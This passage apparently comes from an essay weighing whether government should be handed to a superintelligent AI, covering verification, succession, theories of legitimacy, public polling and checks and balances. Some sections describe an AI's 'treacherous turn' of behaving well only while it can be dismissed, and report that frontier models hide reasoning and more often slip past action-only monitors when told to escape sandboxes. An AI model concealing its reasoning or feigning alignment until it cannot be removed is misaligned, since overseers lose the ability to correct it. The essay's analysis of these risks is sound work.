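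I don't think Zhou's premise rules out a decent AI ruler. Parents and trustees act for people with muddled wishes, and many do it well enough. An AI could let people settle most conflicts themselves and stop only the violence. Zhou's argument does have force against an irrevocable handover, since a small error in whose wishes count would then disadvantage the same people forever.

Supporters reply to Bensinger and colleagues that methods are improving and AI can help improve them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures in small open models and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

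An AI ruler would constantly face situations it had not been trained for, so it matters how far such gains carry over. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that some do. After training to advise people on ethical dilemmas, older Claude models misbehaved at a rate of about zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but did not help in separate audits. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

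The hope that AI will solve the rest of the problem also depends on judgement, the ability for which the evidence is weakest. Baig and colleagues built TASTE because automating safety research requires teaching models to do tasks that are hard to verify, such as evaluating ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents had benchmarks to work towards, but there is no agreed benchmark for a superintelligence's motives.

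### Verification before handover

Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, people would not be justified in handing government over to it if they could not tell it apart from one that was only pretending to be aligned. Alexander imagines that people "determine to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but Teslo wonders how anyone could ever do that.

Plato relied on a long trial, in which the philosophers of the *Republic* spend fifteen years in lesser offices and rule only from the age of fifty. A trial could catch an incompetent AI, and some dishonest ones, but it could not rule out rare betrayals. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions without a serious betrayal, a standard statistical rule lets testers be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. An AI that made a million decisions a year could stay within that limit and still betray people up to 300 times a year,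 and one betrayal may be enough to make its power permanent.

The calculation also assumes that decisions in office resemble those in the trial. An AI that wants power has a reason to behave well while people can dismiss it, and loses that reason once they can't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a change in behavior at that point a "treacherous turn". No trial of this kind can include the period after an irreversible transfer of power, so running more of them wouldn't rule out such a turn, and the testers need to know why the AI behaves well.

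People can monitor AI models by reading the reasoning the models write down as they work, but this is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading visible reasoning.

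Most citizens would have to trust somebody else's inspection of the AI. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, with a high level of access. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses the redactions and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment did not test whether an AI was fit to govern, but a company would have similar commercial reasons for secrecy in such a test, and the public would have much more at stake.

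Voters have never verified a human ruler to anything like this standard either. No one can read a prime minister's mind, and plenty of politicians have lied about their intentions. This argument is fairly strong for an AI that people can dismiss, because they can tolerate some uncertainty about an official whose damage they can limit. It is much weaker for a ruler who will hold office forever. The evidence people should demand before transferring power therefore depends on whether they could take it back.

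### Whether the alternatives are worse

Handoverists may concede much of the above and still say that someone has to deal with superintelligence. Boaz Barak's plan for human control also requires aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become dangerous to the world. Mowshowitz objects that this would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, on competitive pressure. Roon writes that organisations that bet on AI have done so well that, whatever their original goals, they give more and more of themselves to it. Similarly, a government that insisted on human decisions might lose out to one that did not.

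Bostrom makes a more general argument. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Such an agency could end arms races because it would have no rivals. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom imagines a world where any angry person could have destroyed a city using only glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom argues that humanity could survive such a discovery only with extremely effective policing to stop individuals and strong global governance to stop states.

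Bostrom's argument is serious, but it does not necessarily support AI rule. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. States might also police one dangerous technology by treaty without governing anything else together. And Bostrom does not claim to know that there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, so a permanent AI ruler would be an irreversible safeguard against a danger that may not exist.

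Keeping obedient AI under human control has its own dangers. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that also relies on such estimates, so it is best read as a considered opinion. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. The total helps the case for letting AI govern, but the breakdown suggests that rival centres of power still offer some protection.

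Mowshowitz allows one exception, which is not building superintelligence. If stopping its development is possible, the fifth premise is false even on this gloomy view. Teslo's employee believed that stopping was impossible.

Acting on that belief can help make it true. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises Alexander's "plan C", in which the good AI companies would build dangerous AI as early as possible, use their lead to work on safety, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin argues, with what he calls medium confidence, that this is effectively the same as the openly domineering plans of American nationalists, since both groups consider themselves the good guys and accelerate. Every company that races for this reason leaves less time to build an alternative, and can then cite the lack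 of an alternative as a reason to keep racing.

### The succession problem

Suppose all five premises hold, people hand power to the most capable AI in the world, and somebody builds a more capable one a few months later.

This would be the normal course of events at the current pace. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). After seeing that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI would probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose it, working alone, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

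It may not even be clear which system is the best. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra highly intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra unit is the same increase. Benchmarks might rank two systems on some skill without showing whether the difference is trivial or enormous. If a benchmark determined which AI governed, AI companies would also have a strong incentive to train for it.

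Authority could move whenever a better system appears. Whoever trained the leading model would then, in effect, appoint the next government, and each new ruler would need its own verification. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, then by the end of a year-long trial, rivals would have horizons about ten times as long as the candidate's had been at the start. People would have to skip the trial or accept a ruler that was no longer the most capable.

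The incumbent could instead prevent anyone from building a successor. It would have to watch every large data centre in the world, and it could no longer justify its rule by being the most capable system people could have. This option also slightly weakens the fifth premise. If an AI government could halt progress, then halting progress is possible, and states might manage it by treaty before any handover. The handoverist could answer that an AI would enforce the ban better than treaties do, which may be true but would need its own evidence.

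A third option is for the incumbent to design its own replacement, so that people verify only the first ruler and each ruler vouches for the next. Small errors would accumulate. If each succession had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the original aims, they would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving twenty successions, and at the present rate of progress twenty might not take long. The ideal city in Plato's *Republic* similarly begins to decline when its rulers, though wise, miscalculate when to have children and raise worse successors.

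Handoverists could avoid most of these difficulties by no longer requiring that the AI be the most capable. People could set a minimum standard, give an AI that meets it a fixed term, and consider better candidates when the term ends. But someone other than the AI would then have to judge its record and be able to remove it, even if the AI had become much better than them at everything else.

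## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Suppose everyone agreed that a particular AI would govern a country better than its parliament does. Its water plan would keep more farms in business through a drought, and its pension reform would still look wise thirty years later. Would anyone have a duty to obey the AI?

Governing well, having a right to govern, and being accepted as having that right are different things, and each can exist without the others. A foreign army might run a captured city's water supply better than the elected council did, without gaining any right to govern the city. The council had the right to set water quotas even when it set foolish ones. And residents might willingly obey an official who got the job with forged papers.

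*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. It calls a state legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. If a state without authority tells you to pay a tax, you have no duty to pay, and if it also lacks legitimacy, it does wrong by jailing you for refusing. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on AI and power, similarly asks whether the right people are using power, in the right way and for the right purposes. Better judgement mostly helps an AI use power for the right purposes.

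### Experts and bosses

Estlund accepts much of what a supporter of government by AI would say about knowledge. *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the argument for expert rule in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny the first or second step. Estlund thinks neither reply is conclusive. He attacks the third step instead, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls it the expert/boss fallacy.

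A surgeon may be right that you need an operation, but the right to operate comes mainly from your consent. Most citizens have never consented to their governments, so a government's authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that expertise can't be that basis. If one religion, say Catholicism, is true and knowledge gives authority, then its leaders may rule everyone who mistakenly doubts it, which few people would accept. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund replaces Catholics with economists and finds the argument for their authority no better.

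Estlund's own rule is that expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, but many views that are just wrong do. He doesn't define exactly which views qualify.

Reasonable people would accept an AI's claim to mathematical expertise, since a computer can check its proofs. Its claim to know how much orchards matter is much easier to doubt. A devout farmer might suspect that a technology company's training had skewed the AI's moral views, just as Estlund thinks a reasonable citizen might suspect that educated voters share some bias nobody has yet identified. For Estlund, the farmer wouldn't have to prove this, because it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect it.

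But Estlund only conjectures that no ranking of knowers over non-knowers would be generally acceptable. An AI might eventually win wider acceptance than any human elite has, because it belongs to no church or social class. If it gave good advice for fifty years and both believers and atheists came to trust it, his principle would no longer rule out giving it authority. His objection therefore applies to experts whose claims people can reasonably dispute, and it would weaken as the grounds for dispute disappeared.

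Caplan makes a different objection in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He says that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point, because some reasonable people reject majority rule too, and if every reasonable objection defeated a claim to rule, nobody could govern. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund concedes that majorities also boss people, and says he never meant that there could be no legitimate bosses.

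Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must respect the verdict even if it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer. Flipping a coin would be equally fair to both sides, but nobody would think the result binding. In his view, democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. The jury theorem gives conditions under which majorities are very accurate, but his argument requires much less accuracy than that. An AI could still have a large role under this view. If its advice made parliament's decisions more accurate, the AI would strengthen parliament's authority without having any authority itself.

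The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the competent, but he doesn't think expertise alone justifies power over others. He calls that mistake the expert/boss fallacy, in a passage Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He argues instead from incompetence, saying that people have a right not to be subject to decisions imposed by ignorant or irrational voters, much as a defendant can object to a jury that slept through the evidence.

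That avoids the fallacy, but showing that some voters should lose power doesn't show who should have it. Competence in this argument is also a minimum standard. A careful jury doesn't lose its right to give a verdict because another jury is more careful, and a parliament that understands a drought well enough could keep its authority even if an AI understood it better. A handoverist would have to argue that the problems of a world with superintelligence are so hard that no human body meets the minimum. That might be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that the AI is more competent.

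### Raz's test

Joseph Raz's theory is more favourable to AI rule. Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and answers that authority is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. This "service conception" is probably the best philosophical support for Alexander's suggestion that aligned AIs could serve human interests better than people can.

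*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) sets out Raz's two main conditions for legitimate authority. The normal justification thesis requires that a person would follow her own reasons better by obeying the authority than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The independence condition requires that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for herself. The authority must also base its directives mainly on reasons its subjects already have. When these requirements are met, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of those reasons.

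In Placani's example, a yacht club's board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well, and doesn't care about inflatables, loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. If the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might fail the independence condition.

An AI that sets vaccine schedules would plausibly have authority over the timing of doses. Parents already have reason to protect their children from measles and avoid needless side effects, and an AI that tracks outbreaks, immune responses and supplies could choose the age for each dose better than nearly any parent. Choosing twelve months over fifteen makes few people's lives more their own. Doctors could also check the AI's choices by comparing infections and hospital admissions with those in other countries. A specialist who knew about her own child's rare immune disorder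 would have less reason to defer. Whether schools may turn away unvaccinated children is a separate matter, because it requires weighing protection against liberty and many parents care about deciding it themselves.

An AI that set a nation's aims would do much worse on this test. Suppose it decided that the country should preserve village life even if the economy grew more slowly as a result. According to *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017), Raz sees autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world", who partly define what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. If people create some of their reasons by choosing, the AI can't find all of their reasons before they choose. The independence condition also protects this kind of choice.

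A handoverist could reply that a voter in a country of 40 million hardly decides its aims for herself now, so she would lose little. Because Raz's condition is about individuals, the reply has some force against it. Defenders of democracy would need to add that it matters for a people to govern itself jointly, which many believe but Raz's two conditions don't establish. Some aims, such as avoiding nuclear war, also don't require each person to work them out for herself. For aims between these extremes, Placani argues, people may have no common scale for comparing better results with the value of deciding, so they can't tell whether an authority meets Raz's conditions.

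Raz's test therefore justifies authority one subject at a time. It could justify giving an AI official authority over vaccines or air traffic, but not giving an AI final authority over everything just because it is good at most things.

The test also gives democracy no special standing. If a citizen would follow her reasons better by obeying an AI's tax schedule than by obeying parliament's, a fair vote doesn't by itself give parliament a better claim to her obedience. Some philosophers think this shows the test is incomplete. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that it fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate, and *Raz on Authority and Democracy* suggests that any authority democracy has must come partly from the morality of its procedures.

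Another difficulty is whether people must be able to tell that an authority meets the conditions. Raz wrote in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, and argues that Raz has to choose. If he keeps the requirement, an AI whose merits nobody could assess would have no authority, however wise it was. If he drops it, an AI could have authority over people who had no way to find out whether it deserved any, and the theory would no longer preserve what Raz calls self-reliance, in which a person's own judgement leads her to recognise the authority.

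### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to an irremovable AI ruler even if it passed Raz's test. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his view of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if any agent can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never does. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her, but law and custom let him forbid nearly anything she does, so she can do as she likes only while he stays in a good mood. For Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

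By this standard, an AI that nobody could remove would dominate everyone, however gently it ruled. Seth Herd argues that a ruler becomes kinder once nobody can threaten him, but that wouldn't answer the objection, because Pettit objects to the ruler's security itself.

One problem with Pettit's view is that if the mere capacity to interfere destroys freedom, nobody has ever been free, because any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on anyone. Pettit's defenders can answer that scattered neighbours aren't a single agent and would first have to organise, whereas a governing AI could act at once. That answer seems fair, but the argument still doesn't show how bad domination is compared with other evils. A parent whose child has a curable disease might accept a kind master in return for the cure. Pettit does identify a drawback of AI rule that would remain even if alignment succeeded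 completely.

### Rulers whom nobody can understand

Rost argues that Raz, Pettit and most other theorists of legitimate government assume, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly similar cognitive architecture. He calls this cognitive comparability. In John Rawls's theory, citizens must be able to follow the reasons given for the use of political power. In Pettit's, they must be able to notice when interference is arbitrary, and in Raz's, they must be able to judge an authority's record.

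*Lecture I* (2024) had raised part of this worry about existing systems, calling the most powerful ones "deeply, fundamentally inscrutable" and doubting that they could meet a publicity requirement. Showing that each decision was good would not be enough either. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that justifying a decision leaves open whether the proper body made it by the proper procedure.

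Rost assesses a fairly modest arrangement in which a superintelligent system has authority over one specified area, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. The system tries to fulfil its mandate, and people can override or dissolve it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost applies six tests to this system, after trying each on a familiar institution.

| Test | Question | Familiar case | Rost's finding for the superintelligent system |
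| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone punish it? | Central banks | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Unsolved, and progress is uncertain |
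| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' warnings about draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

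The finding on legitimacy depends on a distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they received warnings about its limits. COMPAS was opaque because its developer treated its workings as a trade secret, but anyone with access could have understood them. If a system were incomprehensible, people could inspect every step of its reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

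Rost's most useful claim is that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but its governor still has to answer to legislators, and politicians can appoint somebody else when the term ends. These safeguards all depend on overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing a good job. If overseers can't judge an AI's work, its explanations, its hearings and the threat of replacement all lose their value at once, and adding another committee of the same people wouldn't help much.

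The overall verdict is less secure. Rost defines the system as far beyond any human and then applies tests that require humans to evaluate it, so some of the failures follow from the definition. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged framework wouldn't produce. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the result for superintelligence could still be built in. His better reply is that the failures reveal how much existing theory depends on comparability, which is worth knowing even if the failures were predictable.

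A highly capable system's work may still be checkable, because people can often verify what they could never have produced. Nobody could read the whole of the original Riemann proof, but a computer checked it. Rost accepts that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem. But no proof checker exists for a pension reform, so verification helps most with the decisions that were least controversial to begin with.

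The idea that comparability has always held is also doubtful, since parents govern small children and guardians make decisions for adults with severe dementia. In those cases, other competent adults can watch the parent or guardian and step in. A superintelligent ruler would have no outsider able to judge it, though other AIs might conceivably fill that role. Rost considers only a single system and says that several checking one another could change some of the results.

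He says the strongest defence of AI rule is to judge the AI purely by its outcomes, but he doubts that people could do this independently of the AI. An AI that shaped the economy would also affect the figures people used to judge it, and perhaps only the AI could tell whether those figures still measured what people cared about. This problem is serious for broad aims such as prosperity, but smaller for controlling measles, because parents and doctors can see for themselves who is ill.

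Finally, Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, but admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. Rost makes a good case that legal limits on a superintelligent authority could become ineffective, but doesn't prove that no AI could ever have a right to rule.

### What the public accepts

The most direct recent poll, by Blue Rose Research, surveyed slightly more than 2,000 people chosen to represent American adults. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), which published the results on 28 November, reports that 68 per cent want humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent view an AI-run future negatively, and 59 per cent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) reports that two-thirds also rejected a blissful life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", with little role or control. That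 is close to Pettit's objection, but few people like being compared to a dog, and more might have accepted the same comforts if the question had left out the comparison.

The pollster warrants some caution. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as Democratic Party messaging, because the report's last slide was about finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". That doesn't discredit the November figures, but a second poll from another pollster would be useful.

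Other polls with less specific questions have found similar attitudes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle option. Roser warns that the wording and the answer options can shift such figures considerably. People can also be worried about AI and still prefer it to their current politicians.

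Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how much they trusted artificial intelligence (AI) to do various things. For "make ethical decisions", 23 per cent answered a great deal or a fair amount, 28 per cent not much and 36 per cent not at all, while 13 per cent were unsure. For "make unbiased decisions", 32 per cent answered a great deal or a fair amount. People may be somewhat readier to let an AI apply rules than to let it decide what is right, though YouGov didn't ask about government. In the older *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, 80 per cent agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans.

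These figures are all about Americans, and none compares an AI government with the one respondents already have. They count against any claim that the American public has accepted handing government to an AI, but they don't show that an AI would govern badly. Opinion could also change quickly if people spent years taking an AI's advice and found it good.

Even if most people came to accept an AI ruler, that would not settle whether it had a right to rule. For Estlund, legitimacy depends on what qualified points of view could accept, so a majority's approval wouldn't answer a reasonable minority's objection. Raz gives consent only a very limited role; according to Kirby, it can make a regime legitimate if the regime just falls short of the other conditions. For Pettit, approval matters only if people could act on a change of mind.

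Acceptance has practical value, because a ruler whom most people reject has to rely on force or deception. A fair referendum could also give an AI a better claim to a limited term in office than its ability alone would. But a referendum on permanent rule would bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born, and they could never vote to end it.

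## How checks and balances limit power, and when they fail

Defenders of divided power have to show that a bad ruler does less harm in a country with several centres of power than in a country with only one, and that the division lasts when somebody tries to end it. They can do this without showing that parliaments are wise.

### Power against power

Montesquieu, in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), observed that people who hold power tend to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. His remedy was "that power should be a check to power". He split government into making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. People who both make and carry out the laws can write tyrannical ones and enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws can invent a rule to fit the accused. His argument also applies to good rulers, because he thought that "virtue itself has need of limits".

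Separate offices are not enough to limit power when the same group fills them all. Venice had one body to make laws, another to execute them and a third to judge, but all three drew their members from the same nobility. Montesquieu concluded that the three bodies amounted to almost a single power.

Forty years later, critics of the proposed United States constitution complained that it mixed the three powers, since the president could veto laws and the Senate tried impeachments. James Madison replied in *The Federalist 47* (1788) that Britain, Montesquieu's own model, mixed them too. He argued that powers can partly overlap without harm, but that freedom is lost when the same people hold the whole of two powers. Madison called the accumulation of all three "the very definition of tyranny", whether the rulers inherited their position, appointed themselves or won an election. By that definition,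 an AI that held all three powers would be a tyrant even if it had won a referendum.

Madison had little faith in written rules. Virginia's constitution declared the legislative, executive and judicial powers separate, but in *The Federalist 48* he quotes Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who found that all three had ended up with the legislature. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison therefore relies on self-interest, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each office needs the means to resist the others, and its holders need a personal motive to use those means. If a president starts spending money that the legislature never approved, legislators who let this pass lose their influence over the budget, so even the selfish ones have a reason to object, and they can refuse to approve the next year's taxes.

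This works only if legislators don't owe their jobs or salaries to the president. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and because he expected life tenure to soon end any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

*The Federalist 51* also considers protecting minorities through an authority independent of everyone, such as a hereditary king. An irremovable AI would be close to this arrangement. Madison thought it "a precarious security" because an independent power may side with an unjust majority, or turn against both the majority and the minority. He preferred a large country with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would rarely form.

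### How many should have to agree

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, assesses how hard it is to change policy by counting veto players and asking how far apart their preferences are. Counting the offices in a constitution does not show how hard change is.

Suppose the law lets each person use 100 litres of water a day, and each body prefers whichever limit is closer to its own ideal. Parliament's ideal is 60 litres and the president's is 80. Parliament would accept any limit from 20 to 100, and the president any limit from 60 to 100, so they could agree on anything from 60 to 100. If a senate with an ideal of 70 also has a veto, it would accept anything from 40 to 100, so the range of possible deals stays the same. If the senate's ideal is 95, only limits between 90 and 100 can pass. If its ideal is 110, no cut can pass.

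Tsebelis calls the senate with an ideal of 70 "absorbed" because it would never block anything that the other two accept. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority is also absorbed. François Mitterrand was not absorbed when he faced a right-wing majority. He refused to sign its ordinances, so it had to put them through parliament as ordinary laws. A ruler can therefore disable a veto by filling the office with allies, without abolishing it.

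Adding vetoes protects citizens from harmful decisions but also makes agreement harder, so more vetoes are not always better. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh these two effects in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. The harm a citizen can expect from decisions that other people make against her interests falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero when everyone does. The time and effort of reaching agreement rises steeply near unanimity, because each holdout can demand large concessions. She should choose the voting rule that minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the effort of reaching agreement.

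Suppose a resident is choosing a voting rule for her town. In this invented example, harmful decisions would cost her £90 a year if any one resident could act for the town, £30 under majority rule, £10 if three-quarters had to agree and nothing under unanimity. Bargaining under those rules would cost her £0, £10, £20 and £200 respectively. The totals are £90, £40, £30 and £200, so she should choose the three-quarters rule. If harmful decisions cost her a hundred times as much, the total under that rule would be £1,020, and unanimity would be the cheapest at £200.

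Buchanan and Tullock conclude that different decisions need different rules, and that decisions that could severely harm a person need near-unanimous agreement. An irrevocable transfer of power to an AI looks like the clearest case for such a rule. But they also count the harm people suffer when they fail to act collectively, and a supporter of the transfer who expects an uncontrolled AI race to kill everyone would consider that harm very great.

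Buchanan and Tullock also give some support to a single authority. They compare a dictator with a rule that lets any person act for the whole group, and expect most people to do worse under the any-person rule. For example, a town would waste less on road repairs if one commissioner ordered them than if every resident could order them at public expense. Seth Herd fears a world in which very many people own AI that can invent weapons, which would be a deadly version of the same problem. Buchanan and Tullock add that somebody who expects to be the dictator doesn't expect to be harmed by other people's decisions, which is a good reason to discount what an AI's owner says about the merits of AI rule.

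Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if bargaining is the only cost. If the common good were easy to find and everybody pursued it, people would have little reason to adopt cumbersome democratic institutions, particularly if they could keep the dictator benevolent. Handoverists believe that an aligned AI could meet those conditions. Buchanan and Tullock's case for democracy assumes instead that people have different interests and use politics to pursue them.

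### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose a president tries to cancel an election, and the legislature, the courts, the army, the electoral commission and the press could each stop the attempt. If each fails one time in five, and the failures are independent, all five fail together about 3 times in 10,000 (0.2⁵ = 0.00032).

A common-cause failure is a single event or weakness that disables all five checks. For example, the president's party might control every appointment, or all five might rely on one communications network that the president can shut down. A 5 per cent chance of such a failure raises the risk that all five fail from 0.032 per cent to about 5 per cent (0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00032)), which is roughly 157 times as high.

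| Number of checks | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance with a 5% common cause added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00001% |

Going from five checks to ten barely reduces the risk in this example, while cutting the probability of the common cause from 5 per cent to 1 per cent removes about four-fifths of it. The gap between independent checks and checks with a common cause grows with repeated attempts. Over twenty attempts, the probability that all five checks fail together at least once is about 0.6 per cent if they are independent, but 64 per cent with the common cause.

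Real checks are not identical, and nobody knows the true percentages, but the arithmetic shows why Madison cared so much about who appoints and pays whom. It also shows a danger for a government that relies on AI, even if it never hands power to AI. If the legislature, the courts and the press all used one company's model to summarise evidence and draft their decisions, a flaw in that model, or an order from its owner, could affect all of them at once. Models from different companies might still share some errors.

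### Evidence from leaders who died in office

Comparing countries with strong and weak checks reveals little about rulers, because recessions bring down governments and it is hard to tell which caused which. *Do Leaders Matter* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who left office by chance. It covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 and identified 57 leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents, excluding assassinations. It then compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

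Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six, raises economic growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. In autocracies the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make an economy about 23 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. They detected no effect in democracies or in autocracies with political parties, but the effect was particularly strong in autocracies without parties.

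On average, economic growth did not change when a leader died, because some leaders had been good for the economy and others terrible. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after his death. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent after him. Constraints on leaders seem to prevent some economic miracles along with some disasters.

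A handoverist can use this finding too, by arguing that if people could reliably choose a ruler from the top of the range, constraints would only hold that ruler back. But choosing well is difficult even with decades of data. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that they could distinguish from chance. An AI that has never governed would have no such record.

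Jones and Olken's finding of no effect in democracies does not prove that there is none, and one of their tests does find some under other classifications of democracy. They also can't fully separate constraints on a leader from the way a country selects and removes its leaders. And growth is only one result of government, since an autocrat can deliver plenty of it while jailing opponents.

### Six hours in Seoul

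According to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, the country's constitution lets the president declare martial law after a cabinet review, but the president must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's members ask. President Yoon Suk Yeol tested both safeguards when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024.

The cabinet immediately failed to act as a check on Yoon. He called 11 of its members to his office that evening, and several later testified that he announced his decision without inviting discussion. Courts found that he had left out nine others or told them too late (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

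Yoon went on television at 10:23 p.m. and accused the opposition of sympathising with North Korea. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* reports that the main opposition party called an emergency session at 10:40, and that the leader of Yoon's own party joined the demand to end martial law, which took effect at 11. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly, asked citizens to come and protect it, warned that soldiers would probably arrest legislators, and climbed a fence to get in. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that the army announced media controls and a ban on political activity at 11:28 but took no immediate steps to enforce them. By about midnight, more than 150 of the 300 members had arrived, enough for a vote, though many struggled to reach the chamber.

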